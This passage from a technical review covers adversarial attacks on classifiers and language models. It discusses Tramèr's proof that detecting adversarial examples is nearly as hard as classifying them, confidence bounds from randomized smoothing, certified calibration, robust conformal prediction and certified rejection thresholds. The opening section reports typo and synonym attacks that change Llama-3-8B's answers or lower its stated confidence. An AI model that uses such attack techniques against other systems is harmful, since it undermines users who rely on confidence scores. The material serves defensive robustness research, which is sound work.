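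Typing errors can lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. When Llama-3-8B rated its confidence step by step on general-knowledge questions, typing errors lowered its final confidence on 30% of them, by 15.6 points on average. The errors changed 8.8% of the right answers and 14.7% of the wrong ones. Even if confidence fell every time the answer changed, it must also have fallen on at least 15% of all questions without the answer changing.

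When the same model gave only an answer and a confidence score, the synonym attack lowered the score on 7% of the general-knowledge questions but changed at least 15.9% of the answers. Many answers therefore changed with no fall in stated confidence, so a user checking the score would have had no warning.

These results show that stated confidence can change while the answer stays the same, but not that an attacker can reverse the confidence ranking of right and wrong answers by editing text. The attacks aimed only to lower confidence, and lowering it equally for right and wrong answers leaves the AUROC unchanged. An attacker also has less fine control over text than over images, where each colour value can change by a tiny amount.

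## What can be proved about assessment under attack

Most of the correctness predictors described so far failed against attacks designed for them. Those failures don't rule out a better design, and a predictor that withstands every attack tried may still fail against a new one. A proof can cover all designs and all attacks at once. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a system able to reject every harmful attack at one budget would also yield a classifier that gives the right answer under every attack at half that budget.

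### From a detector to a classifier

Any classifier that rejects answers with a correctness score below some threshold is a detector in Tramèr's sense. The proof works the same way whether the score comes from the logits, the hidden layers or a second network. The detector is robust on an image x with true class y, at budget ε, if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts the unaltered image x and answers y.
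- For every version of x altered by at most ε, it either answers y or rejects.

The *robust risk with detection* is the share of images on which the detector fails at least one condition. Rejecting an altered image does not count as an error, but rejecting an unaltered one does, because otherwise a detector that rejected every image would have zero risk.

Suppose this risk is β at budget ε. Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and has robust accuracy of at least 1 − β at budget ε/2. This classifier handles a received image x̂ as follows.

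1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its answer.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the detector's answer to that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x, and an attacker has changed x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its answer is the correct label y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find an image within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, because x is one such image. Any image x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and x̂ is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x. The detector accepts x′, so by the second condition its answer on x′ is y.

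If the full budget is 8/255, an attacker using half of it might change a colour value from 120 to 124. The search then covers 120 to 128, all within 8 of the original value.

The search makes the classifier impractical. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take nine whole-number values within 4 of its current one, so there are up to 9^3072 images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search might find an accepted image much sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to.

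Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because turning one valid word into the other takes three flips. The receiver can correct one flipped digit by choosing the nearest valid word, so 010 becomes 000. The unaltered image corresponds to the valid word, the attack's changes to the flipped digits, and the search to looking for a nearby valid word.

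### The converse, and its price

Conversely, given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, we can build a detector for attacks of size ε. The detector rejects an image whenever some change of at most ε/2 would alter the classifier's answer. Suppose an attacker moves x by ε to x̂ and the detector accepts x̂. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. It is also within ε/2 of x̂, so the classifier must give x̂ the same, correct label. The proof needs a halfway point, which exists for the usual limits on changes to images but not for every measure of distance.

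This detector rejects every benign image that is correctly classified but fragile at ε/2, so its accuracy on benign images is only the robust accuracy of the classifier it came from. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves a related trade-off for two classes. Rejection can improve robustness only by worsening performance on ordinary inputs, however the designer chooses which inputs to reject.

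A designer can also reject a narrower band around the decision boundary. *Playing it Safe* (2019) bounds the resulting error by the share of images whose margin is smaller than ε minus the width of the band. Chen and colleagues, whose method uses PGD to find answers near the boundary, extend the idea for two classes. Their detector rejects everything within δε of the boundary. They count an image as a failure if an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted, or can get the image rejected with a change of at most αε. The share of failures is at most the classifier's robust error at a budget of

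max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε).

Setting δ = 1/2 and α = 0 gives a radius of ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. The earlier example of a rejected band of 2/255 corresponds to ε = 8/255, δ = 1/4 and α = 1/2. The bound is then the robust error at 6/255 instead of 4/255, because the classifier must still answer on slightly altered images.

### What published detectors had implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only detection rates, he estimated its claimed robust accuracy with detection as at least

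1 − (benign images rejected + attacked images missed + benign images misclassified),

with each term a share. He then compared the result with the accuracy of the best available classifier at half the budget. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. Some of the results are as follows, with budgets for the largest change to any colour value except where marked.

| Detector and images | Budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
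|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and others, CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (overall size) | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and others, CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (overall size) | 56% | 10% |
| Li and others, CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and others, ImageNet | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The excess was large in most cases but trivial in the fifth row. One claim of good results, for a detector on handwritten digits, was impossible because the attack budget was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could have replaced one with the other.

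The last row, one of the two that passed the check, describes the log-odds test, which Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced to a detection rate of 0%. A claim can therefore pass the check and still be false. The result also depends on which attack the figures come from. The log-odds test's results against ordinary PGD give 95%, which would have failed.

*Certified* systems come with a proof for each image that no attack within the budget can succeed, so weak attacks can't inflate their figures. Tramèr found that certified detectors performed almost exactly as the theorem implies. The best one handled 37% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and the best certified classifier handled 39% at 4/255. At double those budgets, the figures were 32% and 33%. He concedes that the theorem means less here, because anyone with unlimited computation could certify a robust classifier by checking every image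 within the budget. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, later gave a certified network several "reject" classes instead of one. Adding the classes alone could make the model degenerate, but training it to use all of them gave a better balance between ordinary and certified accuracy.

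### How much the argument assumes

The theorem applies only to a detector that withstands all altered images within the attacker's budget. A detector that catches 99% of the attacks criminals actually use may be valuable, but the theorem can't be used to draw conclusions about robust classification from it. The budget must also be measured as a distance, because the proof adds two half-budgets together. Tramèr notes that this rules out stickers and other patches, whose size researchers usually measure by the number of adjoining pixels. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies an attacker who can move an image's internal representation any distance, but only in randomly chosen directions. It proves that classifiers that must always answer are vulnerable to this attack, while a classifier that can abstain is robust to it.

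**Benign rejections count as errors.** Suppose a hospital is willing to send 30% of its scans to a doctor, and its system never accepts a wrong answer on the rest, even under attack. The robust accuracy with detection is then 70%. The theorem gives a classifier with 70% robust accuracy at half the attack budget, which may be unremarkable even though the original system is as safe as the hospital wanted. Counting benign rejections as errors seems to be the biggest gap in the argument for anyone who cares mainly about errors among accepted answers. It also means that a detection claim can't be interpreted without the benign rejection rate.

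**Unlimited computation.** The theorem doesn't rule out a fast, reliable detector, even if every equally robust classifier is hopelessly slow. For certain artificial tasks, as Tramèr acknowledges, learning a robust classifier is provably hard for any practical computer, and those proofs don't carry over to detectors. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) limit the computation on both sides. They prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that, with a quadratic gap in computing resources between attacker and defender, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools every defender in a class. The result doesn't establish which of the two a task like CIFAR-10 has.

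Tramèr argues that good detectors deserve suspicion because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. He cites a proof that, for a simple artificial task, robust classification needs more training data however much computation is available. He also points out that adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 *training* images, so the difficulty lies in new images. His classifier uses an existing detector unchanged and needs no more data, only computation to search around each image it receives. The distinction between data and computation has become less sharp since 2022, because the top leaderboard network learned partly from synthetic images, which are made by computation. But that computation is used in training, and there is still little sign that searching around each input, as Tramèr's classifier does, produces large gains.

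Pang and colleagues reply that learning a useful rejection score may be easier than learning a robust classifier. Their separation theorem holds on the inputs where their rectified confidence is accurate to within a moderate error, even if it is less accurate on others. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't contradict Tramèr, whose proof applies to each image separately. If the detector is robust at ε on an image, the new classifier is robust at ε/2 on that image, so a detector that is robust on half the images gives a classifier that is robust on at least the same half. A score that is accurate on only some altered versions of an image falls outside his theorem, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can find the others.

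### What the factor of two allows

Halving the budget makes classification much easier, so the theorem still allows real gains from rejection. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr used for comparison was right on 85% of images at 2/255, 79% at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. Its accuracy at 8/255 must lie between 59% and 79%. A detector could therefore reach 79% at 8/255, probably well above the classifier's accuracy there, and the theorem would imply only a classifier with 79% accuracy at 4/255, which already exists.

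We can check the robustness that Vashagh and Razavi-Far claimed for their verifier in 2026. The attack budget is 8/255, the threshold rejects about 5% of benign images, and the CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 93.4% of them. When attackers targeted the score directly, the system accepted 57% of the wrong answers. If the attack always fools the classifier, the system catches it on 43% of the 93.4%, or about 40% of images, and rejected benign images could lower this to 35%. At half the budget, the top leaderboard network must be at least as accurate as it is at 8/255, where it scores 73.71%. The claim is therefore plausible, and would be even if the detector were twice as good.

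Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, with the same budget and a threshold that rejects 5% of correctly classified benign images. Their best CIFAR-10 system had a robust accuracy with detection of 57.1% (a robust risk with detection of 0.429), compared with 50.0% for rejecting low-confidence answers from the same kind of adversarially trained network. Their claim also passes easily. The seven-point gain is roughly what we might hope for from a practical version of the converse.

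The layer-comparing detector from 2025 is harder to judge. Its score stayed above 93% with an adversarially trained classifier, counting only images the classifier got right before the attack. If the classifier was right on 90% of benign images, that implies a score of at least 79% at a perturbation size of 4/255, which is close to what the best networks might achieve.

### A floor under the confidence

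*Randomized smoothing* gives guarantees for networks of any design. We add random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each copy and return the most common answer. A small change to the image hardly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible bound for bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. If the top class wins a share p of the votes, and p is above 1/2, no change smaller than

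R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the size of the noise, and Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes of size up to 0.5.

That size is the square root of the summed squared changes to the colour values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5 is small for a standard ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly, it moves each colour value by about a third of one step out of 255. By comparison, changing every value in a much smaller CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a size of 1.74.

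A vote discards the network's confidence, because a copy classified with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore average the softmax probabilities over the noisy copies. If the average for a class is p, then after any change of size up to R it stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ).

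For example, if the average confidence is 0.9 and R equals σ, an attacker can push that average no lower than 0.61 and no higher than 0.99.

These bounds allow for the extreme case where every noisy copy has a confidence of 0 or 1. Kumar and colleagues get a better lower bound from the whole distribution. Suppose confidence is at least 0.6 on 99% of the copies and at least 0.9 on half of them. The average is then at least 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.74. With R equal to σ, the simple bound based on 0.74 guarantees only 0.37. Applying the shift separately to each level of confidence gives

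0.6 × Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − 1) + 0.3 × Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − 1) = 0.59.

The theorem makes no assumption about the network, but the noise must be Gaussian and the limit on the attack must be on its overall size. An exact average would require infinitely many noisy copies of each image, so Kumar and colleagues ran the network on 100,000. This leaves an uncertainty of about 0.006 in the measured shares and a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the method of Cohen and colleagues can't certify a radius above about 0.95 with noise of size 0.25.

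A guaranteed lower bound on a network's confidence is only as informative as the confidence itself. Kumar and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee calibration. In their tests, the certified radius correlated very little with the network's confidence, and many ImageNet images had a large radius but low confidence. Obadinma and colleagues computed these lower bounds for CIFAR-100 images altered by their calibration attacks. The bounds were somewhat lower after attacks that reduced confidence, but the error ranges were too wide to show a clear difference.

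### Worst-case calibration

With bounds for each image, we can ask how badly an attacker could damage calibration over a whole test set. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* starts with the Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method assumes that smoothing has certified every answer in the set, so the attacker can move only the confidences. The worst case then puts each right answer at its lower bound l and each wrong answer at its upper bound u:

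worst Brier score = average of (1 − l)² for right answers and u² for wrong ones.

Suppose a right answer has a confidence of 0.9, with bounds of 0.8 and 0.95, and a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.7, with bounds of 0.55 and 0.8. The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25, and an attacker can raise the score to at most (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34.

Expected calibration error is harder to bound because it bins answers by confidence, and a small change in confidence can move an answer to another bin. The paper therefore uses a numerical search to find the worst assignment of answers to bins. The search can stop short of the true maximum, so its result is an estimate of the worst case, not a proven bound. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks within three points of the best certified accuracy. In the table, calibration training means extra training on attacks that target calibration.

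| Size of change | Certified accuracy | Worst calibration error, adversarial training | Worst calibration error, with calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The calibration bounds might be useful for attacks of size 0.05. At size 1.00, still smaller than a full 8/255 attack, confidence could differ from accuracy by about 0.5 on average. The bounds also leave out every image whose answer smoothing couldn't certify. Real attacks may do less damage than the bounds allow. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network without smoothing, the strongest attack in the paper that left answers unchanged raised calibration error from 0.090 to 0.135 at 2/255. The certificate again needs 100,000 noisy copies per image, and the search for the worst bins takes a few more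 minutes.

### Prediction sets that survive an attack

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes for each input and guarantees a level of *coverage*, the share of sets that contain the true class. To get 90% coverage using 99 labelled images, we record the probability that the network gives to the true class of each image, and take the tenth-lowest value as a threshold q. For a new image, we return every class with a probability of at least q. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, the probability of its true class is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it falls below q, and the set misses the true class, at most 10% of the time.

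A set with one class suggests a clearer answer than a set with several. The 90% applies to all images together, so it may not hold for the images that get a single class. If 80% of images get a single class and all the misses (10% of images) fall among them, 12.5% of those single answers are wrong.

An attacked image no longer comes from the same source, so the guarantee fails. Robust versions restore it by including every class that could have passed the threshold before the attack. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) sets out the reasoning that most smoothing methods share. The set for the original image contains the true class with the chosen probability. For the attacked image, these methods compute an upper bound on the score each class had on the original image, and include the class if that bound passes the threshold. The resulting set is larger and contains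 all of the original set, because any class whose original score passed must also have a bound that passes.

Suppose the averaged probabilities on a received image are 0.55 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.15 for ship, and q is 0.5. The ordinary set contains only dog. If an attacker may have changed the image by σ, the upper bounds are 0.87, 0.68 and 0.49, so the robust set contains dog and cat. The robust set is less informative, and computing it takes many noisy runs unless the method needs only one.

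The earliest of these methods relied on smoothing. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes later methods that either modify smoothing to obtain certified guarantees or replace it with formal verification of the network. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also shows how to keep the ordinary, smaller sets and calculate how far their coverage could fall, for all attack budgets at once. The calculation is efficient for networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change. Another approach is to attack the calibration images too. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance under this approach, and finds that adversarial training makes the sets smaller.

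### A confidence threshold with a proven error rate

The newest result, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), applies the conformal approach directly to rejection. The paper uses an ordinary confidence threshold, λ, to approve answers, and proves a limit on how often an attacker can change an answer and still get it approved. It sets λ as follows.

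1. Collect n unlabelled images, a few hundred in their tests, from the same source as the images the system will receive.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each image and note which ones it can't certify. Only these can lead to false approvals.
3. Add noise once to every image and record the network's confidence.
4. Choose the lowest λ for which

(1 + number of uncertified images with confidence above λ) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

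where α is the tolerated rate of false approvals and r is the size of the attack.

In use, the system adds fresh noise to the received image and approves the answer if the confidence exceeds λ. The right-hand side is smaller than α because the attacker can also raise the chance of approval. With α = 0.05, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, it is 0.027, so at most 12 of 500 calibration images can be uncertified and have confidence above λ. At r = 0.5, the limit is one image. At r = 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.0008, less than 1/501, so no threshold qualifies, which is why the method has no ImageNet result for that value of r.

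| Size of attack | Smoothing: certified | Smoothing: certified and right | Threshold: approved | Threshold: approved and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.08% | 56.11% | 48.53% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 53.61% | 46.29% | 41.70% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 47.62% | 29.01% | 28.04% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | 41.12% | – | – |

These figures are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The threshold needs 51 runs of the network per image, 50 to choose the answer by vote and one to approve it, compared with 2,000 for smoothing. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29% at a size of 0.14 and 0.26% at 0.50, both well below the 5% limit. On a text classifier that sorts news stories into four topics, the threshold approved 70.7% of answers against the insertion of one word fragment and 4.5% against five insertions. The full certificate approved 89.3% against one insertion.

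Both methods certify only that an attack hasn't changed the answer. At an attack size of 0.14, 20% of the answers that smoothing certified were wrong. Among the answers that the confidence threshold approved, 13.5% were wrong at that size and 3.3% at 0.50. The threshold therefore also catches ordinary mistakes, but only its protection against changed answers is proved.

The proof assumes that the attacker can't predict the noise and that the images, before any attack, resemble the calibration images. The 5% is an average over all inputs and over possible calibration sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the rate can be higher for particular classes. For one vision transformer, the measured rate was 5.79% when the method made no allowance for attacks.
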